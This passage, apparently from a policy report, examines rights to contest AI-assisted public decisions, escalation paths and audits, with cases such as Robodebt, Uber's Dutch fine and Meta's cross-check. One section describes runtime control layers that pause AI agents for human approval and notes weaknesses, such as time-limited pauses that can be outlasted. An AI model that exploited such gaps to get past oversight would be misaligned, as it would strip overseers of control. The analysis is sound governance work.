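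She needs the dated history of the retrieval settings to establish whether anyone exerted influence, because neither method can show this. If physiotherapists' reports dropped from third place to seventh across hundreds of files on the day someone edited the ranking rules, she can find out who made the edit, who asked for it and whether either had the right to do so.

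## Independent rights to challenge an outcome

A complete record of Mr Halloran's claim doesn't help him if it stays on the agency's servers. He also needs an enforceable right to challenge the decision. Even if a statute grants this right, an agency can keep successful challenges rare by neglecting any one of the right's seven parts.

### What the right consists of

A letter refusing a claim must tell the claimant that software scored the claim. Otherwise the claimant may spend the appeal disputing a medical opinion when the real problem is a scan that never reached the system. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI uses that affect their rights. The letter should also tell claimants what they can do about the decision. Nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection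 authority did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

He also needs specific reasons. If the agency cites only "insufficient evidence", he will probably send more of the same. If it tells him that it found no surgeon's letter, he will send it. How much detail he needs depends on what he is entitled to do next. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski to argue that someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors counted.

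An agency's reasons are its own account of a decision, so the person affected needs access to the record to check them. Teachers in Houston lacked this access when their school district used a private company's secret formula to score them on their pupils' test results and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017 a federal judge let their due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores.

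The reviewer has to be independent of the first decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which gave US welfare recipients the right to a hearing before an agency cuts off their payments, the Supreme Court allowed a reviewer who had dealt with the case before, but not one who had taken part in the decision under review. AI makes this independence harder. If a new officer opens the same summary with the same 62 at the top, Mr Halloran doesn't really get a second opinion.

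The reviewer must have the power to change the result and to examine how the score was produced. If she may check only whether staff followed the procedure, she will find that they did, because the approved prompt ran, the threshold was 60 and an officer signed.

People who challenge a decision need protection from retaliation because most of them must keep dealing with whoever made it. The agency can call Mr Halloran in for reassessment next year. An employee who disputes an AI-assisted rating sees her manager the next morning. Retaliation is the most common allegation in the discrimination charges that workers file with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The protection should also cover a caseworker who tells a claimant that a document is missing.

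Finally, the agency has to correct similar cases, because an error in a shared system rarely affects only one person. If Mr Halloran wins, the tribunal restores his benefit, but the data feed still drops scans from other people's files, and the agency may find it cheaper to pay the few who appeal than to repair the feed. Individual tribunal rulings against Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same limitation. Houston's school district told teachers that it did not correct mistakes because changing one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score.

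### Why the file has to come before the hearing

Welfare claimants in New York City fought for almost two decades over when they could see their case files. In *Rivera v. Bane*, a class action that began in 1992, they argued that the city's Human Resources Administration did not give them the evidence in those files in time to prepare for their hearings. The state court found that this violated due process. Its judgment of 22 December 1995 required the agency to make public assistance files available before a hearing to anyone who asked in good time. For about ten years the agency had three days to comply. Advocates still call the standard form a "Rivera request".

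Mr Halloran's case shows why the timing matters. If he first reads the summary in the hearing room, he learns only then that it calls him "fit for light work" and omits the condition about an operation. His surgeon could refute this in two lines, but the surgeon's office takes a fortnight to answer letters. Mr Halloran can ask for an adjournment and live without income while he waits, or he can carry on and probably lose. If he had received the file three weeks earlier, he would have had time to get the surgeon's letter before the hearing.

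The New York form covers the evidence packet, which contains what the agency intends to use at the hearing, and any documents the claimant specifically identifies. The documents the claimant identifies are more important for detecting informal influence, because the agency chooses what goes in the packet. In an AI-assisted decision, the packet would naturally include the summary and the score, but probably not the edited prompt, the nine discarded runs or the list of documents that the retrieval software ranked too low. Mr Halloran could ask for those by name only if he knew they existed, so the form should list them, with a box to tick beside each.

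*Rivera* also shows how such a right can weaken. A 2005 settlement replaced the judgment and ended the three-day deadline, and the settlement expired in 2011. Claimants could still get their packets on request in 2020, according to a New York legal advocacy group, but a court order no longer bound the city to specific terms.

### When European law gives a right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.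 A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A caseworker and a decision officer both handled Mr Halloran's claim, so the agency can reply that the article does not apply to him. An organisation seems able to avoid the article just by having someone sign the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the usefulness of the GDPR's explanation rights, partly because of this restriction.

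In *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused. It argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court reasoned that, on this view, the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to explain it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) reads the judgment as giving "decision" a broad meaning in credit scoring.

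*SCHUFA* shifts the focus from formal to real authority, which is the right focus for informal influence. But the case concerned a score that one company gave to another, and it is less clear how far the reasoning applies when one agency both runs the model and issues the decision. A claimant would also have to show that the officers draw strongly on the score. The most useful evidence would be their override rate. If officers had departed from 12 of 6,000 recommendations, an agency would struggle to maintain that they were deciding for themselves, though a low rate can also mean that the recommendations were good.

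The court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated check found her financially unreliable, and the scoring firm refused to explain the result, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. BEUC stresses that the explanation must be good enough for the person to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

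These rights could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would expressly let an organisation fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. This bill is separate from the one that has already amended the AI Act.

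### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced what is so far the biggest penalty under Article 22, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority's case was that software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. Uber had also told drivers too little about this.

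Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that drivers could get human review. It also says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*.

The case may not define meaningful human involvement. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that forwarded the original complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". If nobody was involved in the process, the Dutch authority did not have to decide how much a person must do. An Amsterdam appeal court came closer to that question in 2023, when it found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 would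 require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted. This is sensible, but it focuses mainly on the reviewer. She could meet both conditions and still approve Mr Halloran's refusal in good faith, because somebody had removed "and against" from the prompt before she saw the summary.

The case also shows the limits of complaining to a regulator. A French human rights association brought the complaint for more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the drivers waited six years for this decision. The fine does not go to them, and a Swiss digital-rights group that helped some of them is preparing a class action for compensation.

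### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the people excluded by the word "solely". It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person signs off on that decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc argue that overlap with the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect.

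Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is not in that chapter, and it is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the change was still a proposal, concluded that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, Mr Halloran has had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and no system will legally count as high-risk until December 2027. His lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which is already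 published, but the Council paper's reading fits the text better.

Even when it takes full effect, Article 86 will entitle people to an explanation but not a review. The explanation covers the role of the AI system, but not the role of everyone who worked on it. The agency could truthfully write that the system had summarised the file and scored his capacity at 62, without mentioning the finance officer who asked about the threshold. BEUC wants official guidelines to connect Article 86 with the separate right to complain to a regulator, so that people can act on any breach an explanation reveals. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request.

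### The United Kingdom and two US states

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow solely automated decisions more widely, provided the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data such as Mr Halloran's. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the result. This wording is better than "solely" alone because it makes what the human did relevant. But the special rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, regardless of who influenced that human.

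The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" in September 2026. It found that several regulators each deal with part of the problem and none coordinates the others, so some people harmed by AI will get no redress. It asked the government for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Claimants need one body that must answer them, and can leave that body to recover its losses from the vendor, so this transfer of liability matters less to them than it might seem.

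The United States has no general federal right of this sort, but state laws provide different parts of one. Under Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, a person can question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, they can also learn what they could have done to get a different decision. If the data were wrong, the company must correct them and reevaluate the decision. This is close to a full right to reasons and access, but the company reviews its own decision, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law also doesn't cover government agencies or people acting as employees.

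Since January 2026, Illinois employers must give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and must not use it in a way that discriminates. Workers can complain to the state's human rights department, which is independent of the employer, and the law forbids retaliation. But it gives them no right to reasons for a decision, and no remedy for unfairness unrelated to a protected trait. A manager who adjusts a prompt to favor a friend would therefore not clearly break the law.

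### What appeal figures can reveal

Some of the largest available statistics on challenges come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. These plans often require approval before treatment. The health policy organisation KFF counted nearly 53 million requests for approval in 2024. Insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million (7.7 per cent). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 81 per cent of those appealed. The figures do not show which refusals involved AI.

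People choose whether to appeal, so the appealed cases are not a fair sample of all refusals, and their success rate does not show that four refusals in five are wrong. A class action against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, made a similar inference when it alleged that a tool for predicting how long patients need care had an error rate of 90 per cent, based on how often appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

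About 470,000 refusals went to appeal, and insurers reversed some 380,000 of them, or roughly 9 per cent of all refusals. Nobody re-examined the other 3.6 million, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if those were all correct, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. The high reversal rate may mean that millions of people gave up on good claims, or that most people with good claims knew it and appealed. Some reversals weren't corrections, because the doctor sent a missing document the second time.

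A random sample of refusals can narrow the range, but more appeal statistics would not. The US health department's inspector general examined 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 81 per cent, but if the same rate held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, well above the number they reversed. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures are five years apart and insurers' practices have changed.

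The first appeal goes to the insurer itself, yet it reverses the original decision four times in five. Requirements for independent review may help explain this rate. Someone who took no part in the first decision must decide the appeal, and any refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an outside reviewer. An insurer that knows an outsider will read the file next has a good reason to concede a weak case.

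### Whether a human reviewer corrects the machine

Nearly every law above relies on a person to correct mistakes, so it matters whether people notice biased recommendations. Experiments from 2025 suggest that they often don't.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters might do better.

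But professionals did not do obviously better in a larger study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 people who work in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one that its designers had made fair. Training may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received sound advice.

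In all three experiments, the subject sees a recommendation and decides with nobody arguing against it, so the results bear most directly on the decision officer who signs Mr Halloran's refusal. On appeal, Mr Halloran gives the reviewer a reason to think the recommendation is wrong, and perhaps a letter from his surgeon. This difference may explain how insurers' reviewers can reverse most appealed refusals while experimental subjects mostly accept the recommendation. It is also a reason not to treat routine human approval as a substitute for a right to challenge.

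A tribunal can reduce the remaining risk by having the reviewer read the original documents and write down a provisional view before she sees the score. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were given explanations. These designs didn't eliminate overreliance, and participants liked them less. Staff in a busy office would soon find a way to open the score first.

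### The people whom influence favours

Everything described so far depends on somebody complaining, but people who benefit from informal influence have no reason to object. If the finance officer's brother-in-law applies for the same benefit as Mr Halloran and an analyst reruns his file until the model recommends payment, the brother-in-law will not ask a tribunal to examine the discarded runs, and may not even know about them. In the humanities case, the recipients of the 40 or so grants that DOGE spared had nothing to sue about.

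This distorts what an agency learns from its appeals. Suppose that tampering with the settings causes 200 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful approvals. If claimants appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates, reviewers would reverse about 19 of the refusals and none of the approvals. A director who saw only those figures would think the system was slightly too harsh. She might relax the threshold, which would leave the favouritism in place and add wrongful approvals.

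If only the subject of a decision can challenge it, anyone who wants to exert influence can also see that helping a friend is safer than harming an enemy. The enemy has a motive to appeal and demand the file, while the friend is satisfied with the outcome and has no reason to challenge it.

When there is a fixed amount to give out, a favour to one applicant deprives another, but it is hard to tell which one. If a $60,000 grant goes to a reviewer's friend and there are 50 unsuccessful applicants of about equal merit, each of them had roughly a one in fifty chance of getting the money instead, so the favour cost each of them $1,200 on average. A lawyer would cost more than that, and none of them knows there was a favour. When everyone who qualifies receives a benefit, a favour displaces no other applicant. The loss falls on taxpayers, and US courts seldom let people sue merely because they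 pay tax.

### Who else could bring a challenge

Competitors can challenge public procurement decisions. A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the GAO, which handled about 1,800 such cases in the 2024 financial year. The GAO upheld 16 per cent of the protests it decided on their merits. Protesters obtained some relief about half the time, counting cases in which the agency conceded before a ruling. A similar right would have suited the rival software company in Bellingham, which had money at stake and the expertise to recognise a requirement written to exclude it.

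Protests can cause long delays. A timely protest normally stops work on the new contract until the GAO rules, which can take up to 100 days, and a company that holds the old contract may earn money from every extra week. Protests also raise a privacy problem, since a protester has to see some of the winner's bid to show that it should have lost. The GAO therefore lets outside lawyers read confidential material that they may not show to their clients. The same arrangement could work for research grants and senior jobs. It would be far too expensive for an ordinary vacancy with 300 applicants, where an employer might reasonably prefer to give all of them a short statement of the criteria and let an outsider review a few appointments each year.

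Associations can combine many people's small losses into one case and afford experts. The GDPR allows non-profit bodies to complain on people's behalf, as the French association did for Uber's drivers, and lets member states allow such complaints without anyone's instruction. The second power is more useful here because people may not know that they lost out. But an association is accountable to its members, some of whom may have received the favours. For example, a scholarly society that readily sues over cancelled grants may be slow to question a grant to one of its own past presidents.

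An ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints of maladministration, has no such ties, and some, including the European Ombudsman, can open an inquiry without a complaint. An ombudsman with access to the whole caseload could select both approved and refused files, have an officer decide them again without knowing the first result, and see which approvals the officer would not repeat. Ombudsmen usually make recommendations rather than binding orders, so an agency can ignore the findings if it is willing to accept the embarrassment.

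Reviewing approvals can also distress people in a way that reviewing refusals does not. Most people in the sample will have done nothing wrong, and a letter saying that an official is re-examining their disability benefit would frighten them. The ombudsman can avoid most of this by keeping the sample confidential and treating interference and repayment as separate questions. If an approval resulted from interference, the agency should correct the settings and deal with whoever interfered, but it should recover money only from recipients who knew about the interference. The brother-in-law who asked for the favour would therefore have to repay, but not a stranger who happened to benefit from the same altered prompt.

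A random sample will usually miss a rare favour. If five approvals in 20,000 were improper, a sample of 300 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including any of them. The ombudsman would do much better with a hint about where to look, most likely from a caseworker who noticed something odd, such as a file that went through the model eleven times.

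## Escalation paths that can be audited

A caseworker who notices that a file went through the model eleven times needs someone to report it to, preferably not the person who ran it. Most organisations have a formal escalation path, but it may not work in practice. The acting chairman in the humanities case, for example, took his objection to one of the men who had drawn up the list. An escalation audit has to find such failures, as well as doubts that staff never raised.

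### The parts of an escalation path

A working path has six parts. Mr Halloran's agency might fill them in like this.

| Part | The agency's rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The file mentions a medical document it does not contain, or someone with no role in the case asks about its result | Staff raise a doubt only if they feel brave that day |
| Sender | Any caseworker, decision officer or analyst, without a manager's permission | The team leader who wants forty files a day decides which doubts go further |
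| Recipient | The head of casework quality, or her deputy if the doubt concerns her | The doubt goes to the person who caused it |
| Deadline | Five working days | The doubt waits until it no longer matters |
| Power to pause | No refusal goes out before she answers | Mr Halloran gets his refusal while she is still reading |
| Recorded result | Her answer and reasons, in the file, with a copy to the sender | An auditor can't tell an answered doubt from an ignored one |

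The rule must also cover doubts that nobody answers by the deadline. If the refusal then goes out, the person who was meant to answer can decide a case by not responding. If the case stays on hold, Mr Halloran goes without income, much as if he had been refused. The agency could send unanswered doubts one level higher and pay him provisionally in the meantime. For someone who already receives the benefit, a hold is enough, because the payments continue.

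Mr Halloran can appeal to a tribunal outside the agency only after the decision. A caseworker escalates from inside the agency, usually before the decision, and can do so even when the error favours the claimant. Escalation is therefore one of the few ways to catch a favour to the finance officer's brother-in-law, because he will never appeal a decision that benefits him.

A whistleblower goes outside the escalation path to a regulator, a legislator or the press, often because the path has failed or leads to the people involved. Whistleblowers need legal protection because they usually break a rule or a confidence by speaking. Someone who uses the escalation path is following the rules, though her manager may resent it just as much.

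### Holding an AI agent until someone answers

An AI agent can read a file, choose a tool and change an entry in a payments database without waiting for a caseworker, so any pause has to be built into the software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that checks an agent at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit entry. At each point the layer can allow the action or respond in one of six ways.

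In one of these responses, called Escalate, the layer suspends the agent, registers the request with a named authority and lets the agent resume only when that authority responds. In Tallam's example, an agent forms a plan that exceeds a risk limit, and a human approver receives a summary and must accept or reject it. The approver can also send back a narrower permission or an altered plan.

Another response, Pause, waits for a condition to come true but can have a time limit, after which the agent carries on. If an agency configured a time-limited Pause where it needed Escalate, anyone could defeat the safeguard by waiting. Escalate has no time limit in the design, so a neglected request could block a claim indefinitely.

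Two features of Escalate need care in an agency worried about informal influence. The approver gets a summary, so whoever controls the summary has some of the power that Niu attributes to the chancellor's secretaries. The named authority can also be another AI agent with wider permissions, so a person might never see the request.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, the system can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead. A gate connects the reviewer's decision to the point where the software acts, so a rejection stops the action. An agency can test which it has by rejecting a dummy payment and checking whether the money goes out. The same question applies to human reviewers. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that someone must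 have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when things go wrong.

Tallam built and tested the core that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with live agents. The tests covered the speed of its decisions, its limits on delegated authority and the integrity of its records. They don't show whether the software would reliably hold a live agent's action, or how approvers behave when they receive two hundred requests in a morning.

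### Robodebt and the warnings that went nowhere

Many people raised the right doubt about Australia's Robodebt scheme, some of them with officials who could have stopped it. From 2015 the Department of Human Services (DHS) used an automated calculation to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income and had correctly claimed benefits. The department would then demand money back.

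The robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI to calculate debts, but the question of who could stop it would have been the same for a language model. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the public inquiry, which published its findings in July 2023 in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

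In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Jason Ryman, a director there, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service.

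In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time. A DHS brief to its minister in January 2015 still mentioned a possible need for new legislation, but the proposal that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, later put to Cabinet did not. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Australia's anti-corruption commission has since cleared him of corruption and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice he received was misleading.

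From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", the Robodebt royal commission found, and kept averaging. Neither it nor the Department of Social Services (DSS) appealed, which would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made them public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's conclusion that DSS was therefore "shielded from the adverse publicity". Losing such cases did the departments little harm, since each ruling cancelled only one person's debt.

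The former manager of the appeals branch testified that she had not read the key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Staff had other work, and working out what a ruling implies takes longer than reading it, but the branch only needed to identify the decisions that the department had lost on a point of law and count how often the same point came up.

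Even the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog that investigates complaints about federal agencies, softened its draft report by removing wording about the scheme's legality, although its staff were not convinced by DSS's legal advice. The senior official responsible told the commission that his team "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". The commission listed at least seven reasons for him to doubt that the scheme was lawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

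In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that the averaging was unlawful. DSS never asked the firm to finalise it, and the scheme continued for more than a year, until shortly before the Federal Court declared one of the debts invalid in November 2019. Lawyers have good reasons to send drafts, since the client may have given them the wrong facts. But a draft also lets officials who dislike the answer say that the department has no final advice on the question.

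Under the definition used here, an official exerts informal influence by knowingly withholding a legal opinion, but not by never opening it. The person with the false debt is no better off in the second case, which is a reason to set a deadline that applies regardless of what anyone knew. If DSS had kept a register of legal questions with a due date for each answer, an auditor could have found the 2018 opinion by looking for entries that were months overdue, without proving anyone's intent.

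The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Several aim to stop officials from ignoring the tribunal's decisions again, by identifying those that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to the departments' attention. In October 2024, a new tribunal replaced the old one, and it must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law. The commission also wanted a body to monitor automated decision-making by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

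Other commitments are vaguer. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) commits the departments to considering feedback from customers and staff when they design policies. Somebody may well have considered the feedback Collins gave in 2014, which would have been enough to meet this commitment. It identifies who gives feedback but includes no deadline, no power to pause and no recorded result.

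### Extra review for prominent accounts at Meta

An escalation path can also be too generous to some people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, normally removes a post as soon as its software or human reviewers find that it breaks the rules. Under a programme called cross-check, such posts from accounts on a special list stayed up until more people had reviewed them. The programme began in 2013, but the public learned how it worked only in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

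Meta's cross-check list addressed a real problem. The company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. A wrongful removal matters more when it silences a journalist in a war zone or a ministry during a flood. In October 2021 the list had about 660,000 entries, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included human rights defenders and politicians, but also valuable advertisers, whom Meta listed partly to protect its revenue. Until September 2020 most employees could add an account. Since then any employee has been able to propose one, but only a designated group can add it.

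Meta asked the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its content decisions, to examine the programme. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Reviews took more than five days on average, so posts that Meta had already identified as breaking its rules stayed visible while they were spreading fastest. Reviewers of listed accounts could also apply exceptions, such as one for newsworthy posts, that reviewers of ordinary accounts usually couldn't.

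Judged by the six parts in the table, cross-check had a strong power to pause but a poor trigger, which depended more on whether an account was on a list than on doubt about a particular post. It had no effective deadline. The recorded result was also inadequate, because Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without that comparison, neither Meta nor the Board could tell whether cross-check was preventing mistakes or just giving listed accounts special treatment.

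The order of review also favored leaving posts up. In general, a regional team looked at a listed account's post first. If it thought the post broke the rules, a specialist team checked that conclusion. If it thought the post was acceptable, the review ended there. A regional employee who wanted to please an advertiser could therefore leave the post up without anyone else's agreement, but a colleague who wanted to remove it needed the specialist team to agree. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err toward leaving posts up because of "the perception of censorship".

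Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, promised to assess one, and refused five. It would not publicly mark the business partners, politicians and media accounts on the list, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage people to game the system. That concern is reasonable for a dissident but much weaker for a car manufacturer. Meta also would not publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting extra review, which is probably the most direct measure of the programme's harm.

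Meta did clear its backlog, and resolution time fell by 96 per cent for nine in ten of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, according to The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half*. The halving in that headline was a 55 per cent cut to "technical corrections", a separate list of accounts that Meta automatically exempts from certain kinds of enforcement (Oversight Board, *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, 2023).

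In March 2025 Meta asked the Board how it could extend cross-check to more users. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes one result, which was more investment in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and takes the majority view. This protects more users and relies less on who posted. But in its report for the second half of 2025, published in March 2026, Meta was still validating the figures that the Board had wanted it to publish. More than three years after the Board's opinion, outsiders could not check whether the extra review made decisions more accurate.

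### When only disagreement needs a reason

A similar tilt can arise in a welfare office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool used in the Netherlands that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. Eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman and campaign groups took part in the study. One of them, a legal adviser at a campaign group, pointed out that the city's public register of algorithms stresses the caseworker's final say but can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that a caseworker might be short of time and have to write a report whenever she departs from Avola's advice, while quality staff check whether the departure was justified.

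This was one participant's conjecture. The researchers interviewed no caseworkers and did not establish whether the city requires reasons for agreeing with Avola. But suppose an office requires reasons only for disagreement, in a report that takes twenty minutes. Caseworkers think 60 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. They override 30 and let the other 30 through because they are busy. Quality staff then read the 30 reports and find 6 of the overrides unjustified.

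The office now has a 20 per cent error rate for its caseworkers but no error rate for its software, because nobody examined the 970 agreements. A manager could sincerely conclude from these figures that the staff are the weak point and ask for fewer overrides. Avola's paperwork has a similar gap. The city wrote in a rights assessment that de Troya and colleagues obtained that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

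The rule also makes it easier to influence a caseworker informally to follow the advice than to depart from it. If she departs from it, she must write a report that quality staff will read, but discouraging her from doing so leaves no document, as when the supervisor remarked that the team had been generous with shoulders.

A symmetric rule would impose the same requirements on the caseworker whichever way she decides. Full reports on all 1,000 cases would take 333 hours, which no office would accept. But she could write one sentence for every case, naming the document that settled it, and a full report for a random 5 per cent. This would take about 33 hours if each sentence took a minute. Some of the sentences will be boilerplate, especially if she lets a language model write them, so the rule should require each one to include a page number that a reviewer can check.

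A reasonable argument for treating overrides more strictly is that a caseworker can use them to help a friend. The agency can address this risk by having the auditor read every override afterwards, so that the extra work falls on the auditor and doesn't discourage the caseworker from overriding.

### An audit of Mr Halloran's agency

Suppose an auditor reviews the agency, which decided 20,000 claims last year. She first uses the case system, rather than the team leaders' monthly reports, to list all 600 overrides and 800 escalations. She also needs a list of cases that someone should have escalated. A missing medical document is one trigger for escalation, so she searches for files that mention a medical document they don't contain, and finds 1,200. Staff escalated 700 of those. She would expect to find suppressed doubts among the other 500, which she would have missed by reviewing only the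 escalation log.

Next, the auditor compares how often different teams escalated similar cases. Among files with a missing document and a score between 55 and 65, one team escalated 70 per cent and another 20 per cent. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a caseworker in the second team who rings the hospital and gets the document the same day. She also looks for the opposite problem, seen at Meta, of people receiving an extra review that the rules did not call for. If most of those claimants had a letter from a local councillor in the file, they were getting privileged treatment.

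She then draws random samples of the overrides, the agreements and the 500 silent cases. If 2 per cent of the logged overrides are improper, each one she picks has a 98 per cent chance of being proper, so the chance that 100 of them include at least one improper override is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

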